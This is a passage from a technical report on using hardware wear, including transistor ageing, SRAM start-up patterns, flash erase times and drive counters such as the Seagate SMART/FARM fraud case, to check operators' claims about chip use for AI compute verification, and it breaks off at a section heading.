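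| Time exponent n | Source of the value | Error in hours if the shift reads 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Lowest of the earlier results that Gao and colleagues collected | 108% |
| 0.17 | Recent models, according to Babu and colleagues | 75% |
| 0.20 | Gao and colleagues' own measurements on four manufacturing processes | 61% |
| 0.25 | Usual value in the most common physical model, according to Lanzieri and colleagues | 46% |
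| 0.40 | Highest value that White cites | 27% |

The value of 1/6 (about 0.167) is almost the same as Babu and colleagues' figure and is in the lower part of the 0.13 to 0.3 range that Gao and colleagues found in earlier work.

Suppose an operator's log shows that a chip ran for 6,000 hours when it ran for 9,000. With a time exponent of 1/6, the extra 3,000 hours increase the BTI shift by only 7%. Running the chip for the logged 6,000 hours at 76 °C instead of 70 °C would produce the same increase. To catch the false entry, the verifier would have to measure the shift to within a few percent and know the chip's past temperature to within a few degrees.

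Voltage may matter even more. If, for illustration, the shift grew as the cube of the voltage, the time needed to reach a given shift would fall as the eighteenth power of the voltage. A chip that ran at 5% above the assumed voltage would then seem to have been in use for 2.4 times as long as it was. AI chips adjust their own voltage as their workload changes, so even an honest operator might not know the exact voltage history.

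Hot-carrier damage would be a better measure of time than BTI. Its time exponent lies between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Babu and colleagues, so a 10% error in the threshold-voltage shift becomes an error of 15% to 37% in time. It is also more closely related to computation, because it happens when transistors switch. But it raises the threshold voltage, just as BTI does. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Temperature Instability of MOSFETs*, note that hot carriers do most of their damage near one end of the channel, whereas BTI affects the whole channel. A laboratory that examined individual transistors might use this difference to tell the two apart, but a test of the chip's overall speed would not distinguish them.

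An outsider may also lack the numbers the equations require. In *Comparison of Effects of Process Technology-Derived Input Parameters of Die-Level Failure Models*, Vora (2025) lists the inputs for three of the mechanisms, including the thickness of the insulating layer, the gate length and the dimensions of the metal wires. White says that manufacturers generally keep their reliability reports secret to protect their competitive position. A verifier could instead age some chips of the same model in a laboratory and fit the constants to the results. But Zhang and colleagues found that early BTI models could fit test data well and still fail to predict long-term ageing at the lower voltages used in normal operation.

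### Rest, variation and the missing baseline

In BTI, some of the trapped charge escapes when the voltage comes off the gate, and the threshold partly returns to its original level. The equation for BTI leaves out this recovery. Reliability researchers disagree about how much of the damage can recover. Lanzieri and colleagues cite some evidence that all of it can, and other studies that find part of it is permanent. Hot-carrier damage has no recovery phase, and breakdown of the insulating layer is irreversible.

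How a chip recovers before it is measured affects the estimate of how long it was under stress. Gao and colleagues gave transistors the same stress, then let them recover under three different conditions before measuring them. The fitted time exponents were 0.10, 0.17 and 0.26. A 10% error in the measured shift becomes a 159% error in the estimated stress time with the lowest exponent, and a 44% error with the highest. An inspector would therefore need to know how long the chip had been resting, and under what conditions.

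Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in the laboratory. They drove charge out of the transistor, refilled the traps at normal operating voltage, and added up the defects that the stress had created. The total did not depend on the rest period and had not changed a week later. Their model predicts that these lasting defects will account for nearly 90% of the BTI shift after ten years of normal use. However, the method needs direct access to single transistors and readings that take three millionths of a second. Their test devices were also made with processes at least two generations older than those used for current AI chips.

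Alternating periods of stress and rest add another ambiguity, because the estimated time under stress depends on which part of the damage the inspector measures. In the model that Babu and colleagues describe, the shift depends on the share of time under stress raised to the power 0.35. A transistor that is on half the time therefore shifts 78% as much as one under constant stress. With a time exponent of 0.17, a year of such use causes the same shift as about three months of constant stress. Gao and colleagues find that the lasting defects depend on the total time under stress, so an estimate based on those defects would be six months.

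A chip can also age without doing any work. BTI depends on the voltage across the insulating layer, and Lanzieri and colleagues describe constant stress as much more severe than intermittent stress. At the same temperature and voltage, a transistor holding one state in an idle chip can therefore age faster than one that is switching. A real idle chip is usually cooler and may run at a lower voltage, which slows its ageing, but its wear still does not distinguish hours spent computing from hours spent powered on but idle.

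Chips of the same model with the same history do not age identically. *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs* (2014) reports tests that put individual transistors through repeated cycles of stress and rest. Even averaged over 100 repetitions, recovery varied strongly from one transistor to another, and so did the build-up of permanent damage. In one transistor at low stress, recovery had practically stopped after a second. A test that covers millions of transistors will average out much of this randomness, but not differences between whole chips, such as a slightly thicker insulating layer or better contact with the cooler.

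To calculate the shift, the verifier also needs a measurement of the chip from when it was new. Suppose new chips of one model vary in speed by 5% either way, and two years of use slows each by 3%. A used chip that started fast could still be faster than an unused one that started slow. The usual solution is enrolment, in which the manufacturer measures every chip before sale and stores the result with an identifier. Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) point out in *Silicon Dating* that enrolment cannot help with older devices and requires someone to maintain the database. The manufacturer should take the reading after burn-in, a factory test that uses heat and high voltage to weed out faulty chips, because the test slightly ages the good ones.

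Wear has no time stamps, so a verifier needs two readings to show that a chip aged during a particular period. The change over a period of given length shrinks as the chip gets older. If the shift grows as time to the power 1/6, the first three months of steady use cause about 61% of the shift that the chip will have after five years, and the fifth year adds less than 4%. Measurement errors could therefore hide months of use in an old chip, even if the same errors would hardly matter in a new one.

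### What a temperature record adds

A record of the chip's past temperature removes one of the main unknowns. The verifier can calculate the wear for each hour and add up the results. The full record is much more useful than an average, because each additional degree speeds up wear by more than the last. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip that spends half its time at 55 °C and half at 85 °C wears about 4.5 times as fast as one that stays at 55 °C. A calculation using only the average temperature, 70 °C, would put the wear at about three times the 55 °C rate.

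The record must also be accurate. If a sensor reads 70 °C when the transistors are at 75 °C, the calculated rate of wear is too low by a factor of about 1.4. The sensor's distance from the hottest part of the chip could alone cause such a gap. The activation energy must suit the wear mechanism too. Pecht (1993), in a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, questioned describing a whole device with one activation energy.

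Unlike wear, a temperature record can have time stamps. If the log lists a chip as idle in March but the record shows it at 80 °C all month, the verifier has a specific discrepancy to investigate. Temperature is the same kind of evidence as a power reading and has the same limits. A chip may be hot because it is training a model, because it is serving customers or because a fan has failed. The record also doesn't show the voltage. If the temperatures come from the chip's own sensors, a dishonest operator could falsify this telemetry.

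Wear could provide a rough check on a chip's temperature record, because the measured damage has to be possible at the recorded temperatures. Suppose the record shows that the chip never went above 85 °C, and the verifier also knows its highest voltage. Laboratory tests on the same model show that the measured shift would take 8,000 hours at both limits. This is a minimum, because the shift would take longer if the chip ran cooler, ran at a lower voltage or had periods of rest. If the measured shift could be 10% too high, the minimum falls to about 4,500 hours, before any allowance for differences between chips. A log showing that the chip was powered on for 3,000 hours would then conflict with the temperature record or the voltage limit, but a log showing 6,000 hours would not.

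The reverse argument is weaker, because little wear does not prove little use. The chip may have run cool, at low voltage or with long rests, and part of the shift may have recovered.

With suitable reference measurements, degradation models can support these claims:

- A chip declared unused has in fact been in use.
- A chip has aged since an earlier measurement.
- A chip has been powered on for at least a certain number of hours, to within roughly a factor of two, if the verifier knows the limits of its temperature and voltage and can measure the shift to within 10%.

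They cannot establish:

- how many FLOPs the chip performed
- the dates on which it ran
- which program it ran, or whether the work was training or inference
- how much of its time with the power on it spent computing.

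## What measurements on used chips have shown

Most experiments that infer a chip's past use come from research on detecting recycled parts. Researchers usually age a few chips artificially or simulate the ageing on a computer. Large studies of chips that aged in ordinary use are rare.

### Sensors built into the chip

The usual ageing sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters (circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0). The odd number keeps the signal flipping back and forth, at a rate that depends on the speed of the transistors and falls as they age. A designer can place two identical oscillators side by side, run one whenever the chip is on, and keep the other switched off for comparison. Because both are in the same spot on the same chip, the difference between their rates mostly reflects use, and nobody has to measure the chip when it is new.

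In *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current*, Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues trace the idea of an on-chip ageing sensor to the "silicon odometer" of 2008, which was designed to study ageing rather than fraud. The first version for recycled chips, in 2012, could recognise a chip as used only after about a month of use. A 2016 version needed only three days of continuous use, but it sometimes confused new chips with used ones, because manufacturing differences between oscillators can be larger than the effect of ageing after so short a time. Extra pairs of oscillators reduce the errors but take up more of the chip. A 2014 design avoided the problem by recording the total time in use in antifuse memory, which the chip can write to but not erase.

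Williams and colleagues cite an accuracy above 99% for ring-oscillator sensors in telling used chips from new ones within a month of moderate use. This figure does not cover estimates of how long a chip has run.

Alnuayri and colleagues propose measuring how long the charge in an oscillator takes to leak away after the oscillator switches off. Ageing reduces the leakage, so the charge lasts longer. In their simulation of an oscillator made on a 22-nanometre process, one month at 25 °C raised the discharge time by 20% but lowered the oscillator's frequency by only 7%. Such a sensor cannot measure hours of use without a temperature record, because three months at 75 °C lengthened the simulated discharge time by 59%, almost as much as the 60% from three years at 25 °C.

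Williams and colleagues knew of no system that had ageing sensors. The sensors take up space and require a change to the chip's design, and the manufacturer would pay for them while much of the benefit went to buyers of second-hand parts. Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* that an always-on oscillator also uses a lot of power. Alnuayri and colleagues think the cost would be small, because modern chips already contain ring oscillators for checking the manufacturing process. But a sensor can help only with chips whose makers included it and let outsiders read it.

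### Start-up patterns in memory

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory inside a processor. Each cell consists mainly of two inverters that hold each other in one of two states. When the power comes on, the inverters drive the cell toward opposite states, and the one whose transistor has the lower threshold voltage usually determines which state it settles in. In most cases, a given cell therefore starts with the same value every time.

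These starting values gradually change as a chip is used. While a cell stores a 0, BTI raises the threshold voltage on one side of the cell, which makes it more likely to start as a 1 next time. Storing a 1 has the opposite effect. New chips start with roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so a chip that has spent years holding mostly 0s will start with more 1s than 0s.

Williams and colleagues based *Silicon Dating* on this effect. They ran five typical programs for small devices and found that a bit of memory held a 1 only 23% of the time on average. They then recorded the start-up values of 18 new MSP430 microcontrollers, simple Texas Instruments processors with 512 bytes of SRAM. To imitate long use, they ran each program on a separate chip for 156 hours at 80 °C and 4.75 volts instead of the usual 3.3. According to their degradation model, this equalled about five years of normal use.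 From these measurements they simulated 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips and tested whether their method could tell the used chips from the new ones.

| What the tester knows | Chips classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Only that new chips start evenly balanced and programs store mostly 0s | 79.3% |
| Also the regular start-up pattern of this chip model | 84.1% |
| Which program the chip ran | 92.0% |

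For chips with 4.6 months of simulated use, accuracy was 72.9% without knowledge of the program and 82.8% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. More than 60% of the five-year change occurred in those first 4.6 months.

The five-year figure comes from a degradation model in which Williams and colleagues assumed a time exponent of 0.25. If the exponent were 0.20, as Gao and colleagues measured on other transistors, the same formula would equate 156 hours of stress with about 20 years of normal use.

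Accuracy fell by about 7% after the chips had spent six weeks without power. The stored data had a larger effect. Accuracy dropped to between 64% and 70% when the program filled the memory with English text, whose bits are more evenly balanced. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) found that ageing in reconfigurable chips rented through the cloud can reveal data left by an earlier user, which is further evidence that wear can depend on the data processed.

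Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, tried instead to estimate how long a device had been in use. They studied 154 microcontroller boards from a public testbed in France, each of which had aged naturally over two to 18 months of use. They recorded each board's memory at 1,000 start-ups and described the recordings with 56 features, including the share of cells that started as 1 and how this share varied along the memory.

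They fitted several models to 107 boards and tested them on the other 47. The best model's estimates were wrong by about 24% on average and explained 77% of the variation in use between boards. They also sorted the boards into classes by length of use and scored the results with F1, which counts both missed and false identifications and equals 1 when there are none. With two classes, above and below nine months, the best score was 0.94. With three classes of six months each, it fell to about 0.65.

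In the earlier example, an operator's log shows 6,000 hours for a chip that ran for 9,000. An average error of 24% on 9,000 hours is about 2,200 hours. The hidden 3,000 hours exceed this, but not by enough to support an accusation.

The true accuracy may be better or worse than 24%. The researchers counted a board as in use whenever someone had booked it, although it may have done little during the booking, so some of the apparent error may come from the records. But the boards were all the same model and served the same kind of users, and chips from different data centres might differ more in temperature and workload.

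The study also suggests that a varied workload blurs the evidence. The researchers examined seven other microcontrollers, which had run a single program at a particle accelerator in Hamburg for two years. In one, the start-up values showed a clear boundary between the memory the program had used and the rest. The testbed boards showed no such boundary, probably because their users had run many different programs. An AI chip that runs many different jobs would be more like the testbed boards.

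### Signal delays and electrical reflections

An inspector could also look for the slowdown that ageing causes, but it may be no larger than the differences between new chips. Vakil and colleagues note that designers usually leave a speed margin of only 5% to 10% to cover five to seven years of ageing. Williams and colleagues cite the best non-destructive test based on general electrical measurements, which classified only 19.2% of recycled microcontrollers correctly.

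Vakil and colleagues therefore compare different parts of the same chip. Some signal paths age faster than others because their transistors spend more time under stress or switch more often. The method uses the chip's design files to predict which paths will age most and which least. It then measures the delays on the suspect chip and fits a model to the paths expected to age most. This model correctly predicts the delays of the other group if the chip is new, but overestimates them if the chip is used, because it was fitted to paths that had slowed more with age. The method flags the chip if the average mismatch reaches 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

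All the evidence for this method comes from simulation. Vakil and colleagues simulated five circuits on a 32-nanometre process at 125 °C, at 13 ages from zero to 12 months. The mismatch was below one picosecond in the new circuits, between 12 and 36 after one month, and between 39 and 104 after a year. The method classified all 65 cases correctly, but only five of them were new circuits, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Each design would also need its own conversion from mismatch to age, because a mismatch of about 39.5 picoseconds corresponded to three months of use in one circuit and 12 months in another.

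An inspector without a chip's design files can compare neighbouring parts of the chip that should be almost identical. *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022) does this for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the user can rearrange, by comparing the frequencies of ring oscillators in adjacent blocks. These frequencies should be similar on a new chip, so the method needs no known-new chip as a reference. An inspector cannot add such oscillators to a GPU, because its circuits are fixed.

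In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, Saadat Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) measured chips from the outside by sending weak signals at 1 MHz to 1 GHz into a microcontroller's power supply lines and recording how much was reflected. Ageing raises the resistance of transistors, which changes the reflection. They measured 12 new boards of one model and 10 of another as a reference, then aged one chip of each model for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of 3.3.

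In some frequency bands, both aged chips fell outside the range Saadat Safa and colleagues had set for new ones, which was within three standard deviations of the average. But two aged chips are a very small sample, and the researchers did not check whether a new chip from outside the reference group would stay within the range. The program loaded on a chip also affects the reflection, so they had to reload the same program before measuring. An inspector would likewise need to stop the chip in a known state.

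Tests on real aged chips remain scarce. *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (2026) describes a way to monitor ordinary microcontrollers by finding the highest frequency at which they still work. The method detected deliberately worsened operating conditions, but the paper leaves tests on a range of aged devices to future work.

### Ageing and failure in data-centre GPUs

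No published study appears to have used wear to estimate how long a GPU or other AI accelerator had been in use. Recent research on these chips deals with related questions, such as how to identify a chip, why it slows down and when it fails.

Tee and Happel (2026) showed in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that software can measure small differences between individual AI chips. On 24 rented H200s, they had the processors inside each chip race to update a shared counter, and used the order in which the processors reached it as the chip's fingerprint. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was always right. They have not yet established whether a fingerprint stays stable over a chip's life. Drift would make chips harder to identify, but it might also show how they age.

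A GPU can be slow for reasons other than age. *Guard* (2026), which describes a system for finding slow machines in large training clusters, lists ageing as one of several causes, along with overheating and an unstable power supply. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) models ageing in AI chips that adjust their own voltage, without the designers' usual worst-case assumption. It forecasts ageing over ten years but does not infer past use from wear.

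Fleet studies observe real chips under real workloads, but they record failures rather than gradual wear. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed errors on 1,168 Nvidia GPUs over 855 days. The most vulnerable hardware component was a small processor that handles management tasks for the GPU, and more than 99% of its errors left the GPU unable to continue. The study's main findings concern which components fail and how errors spread, not how errors increase with past use, so a verifier could not infer a chip's workload from such errors.

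The longest record comes from Titan, a scientific supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that reliability depended on how well the system removed heat. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, shows that GPUs at the top of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom. Faults also forced the operators to make three rounds of repairs, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. A GPU's failure may therefore be better evidence of where it sat in the cabinet or how it was assembled than of the work it did.

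Even the failure rate is easy to misread. The data in *SSH-Net* contain about 4,200 first failures among 19,319 of Titan's GPUs over 100,000 GPU-years, or roughly 4% a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a rate of 30% a year, which it derives from a reported average GPU lifetime of about 2.8 years. That average may leave out most of the GPUs that never failed.

The public evidence on modern AI chips consists mostly of statements by people who are unnamed or have a stake in the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported a claim attributed to an unnamed Alphabet specialist that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Google called the claim inaccurate, according to Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* David Bader, a professor of data science, estimates in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really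 last?* (2025) that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with 5% of ordinary processors.

*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief said GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. The blogger Goedecke writes that Google has claimed the same for eight-year-old chips of its own design, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Much of the debate is about money rather than physical wear. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that an older GPU can become uneconomical to run because newer ones do far more work with the same electricity. The age at which companies replace their chips is therefore a poor indicator of how worn the chips are.

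None of this evidence shows whether training wears out a chip faster than other work that keeps it equally busy and hot. To find out, researchers would have to compare chips of the same model with similar temperatures and hours of use but different workloads. The evidence for wear in the surrounding equipment is better. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that rapid power swings are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems. But many chips share this equipment, so its condition could not show which chips did the work.

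### From small chips to AI chips

The experiments on small chips differ most in how many aged chips the researchers measured and what they needed to know beforehand.

| Study | Question | Aged chips measured | Type of ageing | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alnuayri and colleagues | New or used? | None | Simulated, up to three years | A second oscillator on the same chip |
| Williams and colleagues | New or used? | 11, of which five ran ordinary programs | Accelerated, 156 hours | Start-up statistics of new chips |
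| Vakil and colleagues | New or used? | None | Simulated, up to 12 months | The chip's design files |
| Saadat Safa and colleagues | New or used? | 2 | Accelerated, 216 hours | Known-new chips of the same model |
| Lanzieri and colleagues (testbed study) | Used for how long? | 154 | Natural, two to 18 months | Chips with known hours of use |

An AI verifier could meet some of these needs by buying new chips of the same model or measuring the operator's chips on delivery. Estimating hours of use is harder because the verifier would also need many chips whose past use it knows. It could age chips in a laboratory, which takes time or depends on a model of accelerated aging. It could also borrow used chips from an operator whose records it trusts. In either case, the chips would need to have run at temperatures and workloads similar to those of the chips under inspection.

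The SRAM method also requires reading the memory before the start-up software overwrites it, which GPU owners probably could not do without the manufacturer's help. A GPU's much larger memory should average out random differences between cells, but it would not correct for an unknown temperature, voltage or pattern of stored data.

Paired oscillators would probably transfer best, since each pair includes its own reference and does not depend on the data the chip processes. But manufacturers would have to add them or give verifiers access to existing ones, and the result would still reflect how long the chip was powered and how hot it ran, rather than how much it computed. A verifier who could influence the chip's design could instead ask for the signed activity counter that O'Gara and colleagues describe, and use the oscillators as a rough check on it.

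## Wear in storage drives and memory

Flash memory, the storage inside solid-state drives (SSDs), wears mainly when a computer writes to it, whereas transistors in a processor age whenever the power is on. Most drives also record how much data has been written to them. During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash, and these files are large. A verifier might therefore look for traces of a hidden run in the operator's drives.

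### How flash wears out

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that can hold electrons. The stored charge changes the transistor's threshold voltage, which the chip reads as data. The chip writes by pushing electrons through a thin insulator into this layer, and erases by pulling them out. Both steps need more than 20 volts, for about 0.4 milliseconds per write and 3.5 milliseconds per erasure, according to *Experimental Study on System-Level Performance Impact of Read Disturbance in Modern SSDs* (2026). Reading puts only about 6 volts on the neighbouring cells, so it does much less damage than writing or erasing.

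The high voltage creates defects in the insulator, and electrons leak out through them, so a worn cell loses its data sooner. *Life-after-Death* (Buddhanoy, Pasricha and Ray, 2024) measured this on chips rated for 1,000 write-erase cycles. After a heat test that imitated about eight months of storage, 0.03% of the bits in a fresh block were wrong, compared with 0.97% in a block that had been through 1,000 cycles. A drive's error correction can typically handle an error rate of about 0.1%.

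The number of cycles a cell can survive depends on how many bits it stores. *Bit errors as a source of forensic information in NAND flash memory* (2017) gives a typical limit of 100,000 cycles for cells that store one bit and 5,000 or fewer for cells that store several.

A drive writes one page at a time but can erase only a whole block. In one recent chip, a page holds 16 kilobytes and a block contains 2,304 pages. Erasing a block to change one page would be very wasteful, so the drive writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and marks the old one as obsolete. When empty pages run low, it copies the pages that are still valid out of a block and then erases the block. Engineers call this garbage collection. As *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) explains, it leads to write amplification:

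write amplification = data written to the flash / data sent by the computer

Suppose a block has 100 pages, of which 75 are still valid. The drive has to copy those 75 pages to make room for 25 new ones, so storing 25 pages of new data takes 100 page writes, a write amplification of 4. If all 100 pages are obsolete, the drive copies nothing and the write amplification is 1. Large files that the operator writes and deletes whole, such as checkpoints, should usually cause less write amplification than small, scattered database updates.

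### What the counters report

The standard system for reporting a drive's condition is SMART, which the retailer Galaxus describes as the industry standard for both hard disks and SSDs. An SSD's wear counters commonly include the data written, the hours powered on and the percentage of life used. Each relates differently to the physical wear:

- Data written usually means data sent by the computer, so it leaves out write amplification. Two drives that have received 100 terabytes each may have written 100 and 400 terabytes to their flash.
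- Hours powered on keep rising while the drive sits idle.
- The percentage of life used is the firmware's own estimate, which usually compares the number of cycles so far with the number the manufacturer expects the flash to survive.

Even an exact count of cycles would not fully describe the damage. A cycle does more harm when the chip is hot and less when the cells have rested longer since the last one. The drive also moves data so that its blocks wear evenly. *PS-WL* (2025), which proposes a way to spread wear across several drives, warns that two heavily worn drives can differ in reliability far more than their cycle counts suggest.

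### What a training run would add to the counters

Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 illustrates the amounts of data involved. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on error correction for AI memory, cites a 54-day stretch in which 16,384 H100s trained the version with 405 billion weights. A checkpoint from which training can resume often stores three 32-bit numbers per weight: the weight and two running averages that the optimizer needs. That makes 12 bytes per weight, or 4.86 terabytes for the whole model. The finished weights alone, in 16-bit format, take 0.81 terabytes.

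| What the operator saves | How often | Saves in 54 days | Data written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | Every hour | 1,296 | 6,300 terabytes |
| Full checkpoint | Every 12 hours | 108 | 525 terabytes |
| Finished weights only | Once, at the end | 1 | 0.81 terabytes |

The amount of training is the same in every row, but the data written varies by a factor of almost 8,000. Conversely, if the operator used half as many chips for the same 54 days and still saved every hour, the drives would receive the same 6,300 terabytes for about half the computation. We can infer almost nothing about the number of FLOPs from the total data written, because it depends on the size of the model and the number of saves.

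The drives may show very little physical wear. The chips that Buddhanoy and colleagues rated at 1,000 cycles hold 256 gigabits each, so 32 of them make a drive of about one terabyte that can write roughly 1,000 terabytes to its flash. If the operator spreads the hourly checkpoints over 1,000 such drives, each receives 6.3 terabytes. That uses 0.6% of the rated life without write amplification, and about 2.5% with a write amplification of 4. A counter that reports whole percentages would rise by three points at most.

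The data-written counters are more useful because they are cumulative. If the log lists the drives as idle but their counters have risen by a total of 6,300 terabytes, the log is wrong. It is also wrong if it describes hourly full checkpoints on these drives but the counters have risen by a total of only 500 terabytes. The second comparison could help a verifier who suspects that a declared training run never took place.

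A low total on the data-written counter is weak evidence that nobody trained a model. The operator may have saved to drives the verifier does not know about, or saved only rarely. Saving rarely is risky in a large run, and less so in a small one, because each hardware failure destroys all the work since the last checkpoint. Low-rank adaptation also writes little, because it needs to save only the small set of added weights. Training reads far more often than it writes, because the chips have to fetch text for every batch, and reading barely wears the cells or raises the counter.

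A high total is also ambiguous, because a company that backs up customers' files, stores video or cleans text for a future training run can write thousands of terabytes without training anything.

### Detecting used flash without the counters

An inspector who does not trust the counters can test the cells themselves. As with processors, most of the research concerns recycled parts.

*Non-Invasive Detection Method for Recycled Flash Memory Using Timing Characteristics* (Sakib, Kumari and colleagues, 2018) measured how long a block takes to erase. A chip erases in pulses of about a millisecond and checks the cells after each one. Defects slow the process, so a worn block needs more pulses and the erase time rises in steps. Fresh blocks of the same model take almost exactly the same time, so even one extra pulse is noticeable.

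They wore out 100 blocks on each chip and looked for when the erase times of fresh and used blocks no longer overlapped. On a Micron chip rated for 5,000 cycles, this took 16 cycles, or 0.32% of its rated life. Across all the chips, the method could detect use after between 0.05% and 3% of the rated life. Use was detectable earlier in chips with smaller cells or more bits per cell. Writing time and the number of wrong bits also changed with use, but they varied too much between fresh blocks to be as reliable.

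Erase time is less useful for measuring how much someone has used a chip. In *Fortifying the NAND Flash Supply Chain with Innovative Security Primitives*, Buddhanoy and Ray (2024) tested a newer design with 64 layers of cells and three bits per cell. Erase time rose after about 50 cycles and then stayed the same until about 500, so a block with 60 cycles looked like one with 450.

They therefore measured how well the cells kept their data. They wrote random data to the chip, heated it for five minutes to imitate about 42 days at room temperature, and counted the errors. The error rate rose almost in a straight line up to 800 cycles, so an inspector with reference measurements could estimate how many cycles a chip had been through. In samples of 100 blocks for each level of use, the error rates of fresh blocks hardly overlapped with those of blocks that had been through more than 100 cycles.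 The error rates at different levels of heavier use overlapped slightly.

Neither test on this chip would detect the Llama-sized run in the example above if its hourly checkpoints were spread over 1,000 drives. Each drive would go through 6 to 25 cycles, which is below both the 50 that change the erase time and the 100 that clearly change the error rate. If the operator used only 20 drives, each would go through at least 315 cycles, and both tests would show heavy use. The tests are therefore better at exposing a drive whose counters have been set back a long way than at detecting a single run.

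The two tests also have practical drawbacks. Buddhanoy and Ray put bare chips in a socket on a custom board, because a drive's controller normally corrects errors before anyone can count them. Sakib and colleagues think existing devices could measure erase time after a software update, but the verifier would then have to trust that software. Both tests erase the blocks they examine, so an operator would have to move its data first. The reference chips also went through their cycles much faster than in normal use, with little time to recover in between. Heat can partly repair worn cells, so a chip's condition may understate its past use.

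Another method tests whether anyone has rewritten particular data, which could matter if the log is on a flash drive. In *A Reliability-Physics-Based Approach for Data Tampering Detection*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately store a few wrong bits among the data as marks. Error correction hides the marks from ordinary users. Anyone who reads the corrected data, changes it and writes it back normally erases them, so missing marks show that the block has been rewritten. On four types of chip, more than 99.5% of the marks worked as intended. With six marks per block and a random error rate of 1%, the chance that a rewritten block still appears untouched is about one in seven million. But the marks must be placed before the data is rewritten, and they don't show how much the drive has been used.

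### The used Seagate drives of 2025

Magnetic hard disks, which data centres use for bulk storage, do not wear out with each write as flash does, so an inspector depends more on their counters. A fraud in early 2025 showed that those counters can mislead.

The German technology site Heise first reported the problem in *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*. A reader had bought two 14-terabyte Seagate drives as new in early January. Their SMART values looked normal. A few days later he checked Seagate's Field Accessible Reliability Metrics (FARM), a second record with its own count of operating hours. It showed that the drives had already run for about 10,000 and 15,000 hours. He ordered replacements from another dealer, and these had run for 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed to Heise that SMART values can be reset, and said the FARM figures were probably correct.

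Almost 200 readers then reported similar purchases, and their drives averaged about 25,000 hours of use, or nearly three years, according to Heise's *Hard disk fraud*. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate responds to fraudulent hard drives scandal* reported that Seagate denied supplying the drives to the resellers. In its statement *The second-hand hard drive market* (2025), Seagate said it suspected that business customers had bought the drives new and later resold them, and that someone in the second-hand trade had then passed them off as new.

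The second record did not remain reliable for long. Heise's *Even more sophisticated* describes later drives on which the fraudsters had also changed the FARM operating hours so that the two totals matched. A third set of figures, the hours for each of the drive's read-and-write heads, still showed that the drives had been used. In May 2025, Malaysian officials and Seagate staff raided a workshop outside Kuala Lumpur, where they seized almost 700 Seagate drives and also found drives from Toshiba and Western Digital. Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* notes that fraud with those two brands is harder to prove because their drives do not keep a comparable second record.

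If two records disagree, a verifier has strong evidence that someone has altered one of them, but both may be false even if they agree. A verifier can't learn much about what the drives were used for, even from the genuine figures. Heise thinks most of these drives came from farms for Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for setting aside storage space, so their roughly three years of continuous operation probably had nothing to do with AI.

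### Why working memory keeps no tally of writes

While a GPU is computing, it keeps the model's weights and other data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge enters and leaves through a transistor that switches on at an ordinary voltage, so writing does not force electrons through an insulator as it does in flash. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second, whether or not a program is using the cell.

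DRAM therefore has no practical limit on the number of writes, and manufacturers have no reason to count them. The transistors around the cells still age with heat and voltage, like those in the processor. The closest thing to a wear record is a list of errors and repairs.

Many memory errors are not caused by wear. Particles from cosmic radiation can flip bits in a healthy chip, and *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* used a neutron beam to study such errors in GPU memory. Other errors come from permanent defects.

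The records also leave out many errors. HBM corrects some internally, and many AI chips add another layer of correction outside the memory, as *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) explains. On the Nvidia GPUs that Cui and colleagues studied, the system corrects single-bit errors without logging them. It does log double-bit errors, which it can detect but not correct.

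After such an error, the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare one and logs the replacement. NVIDIA lists this feature, row remapping, for its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips, and Linux supports a similar one for AMD's MI300. Each section of memory (a bank) has a limited number of spare rows. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster, reports that eight row replacements in one bank for uncorrectable errors trigger a warning that the GPU needs replacing.

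A row replacement is lasting evidence that the chip had a fault, but not that it had worked hard. The same study describes one GPU whose row replacements increased just as an uncorrectable error stopped it. Another GPU had no row replacements or logged errors in the period shown, but the operators had to replace it because its host computer no longer recognised it.

### What memory errors reveal about age and load

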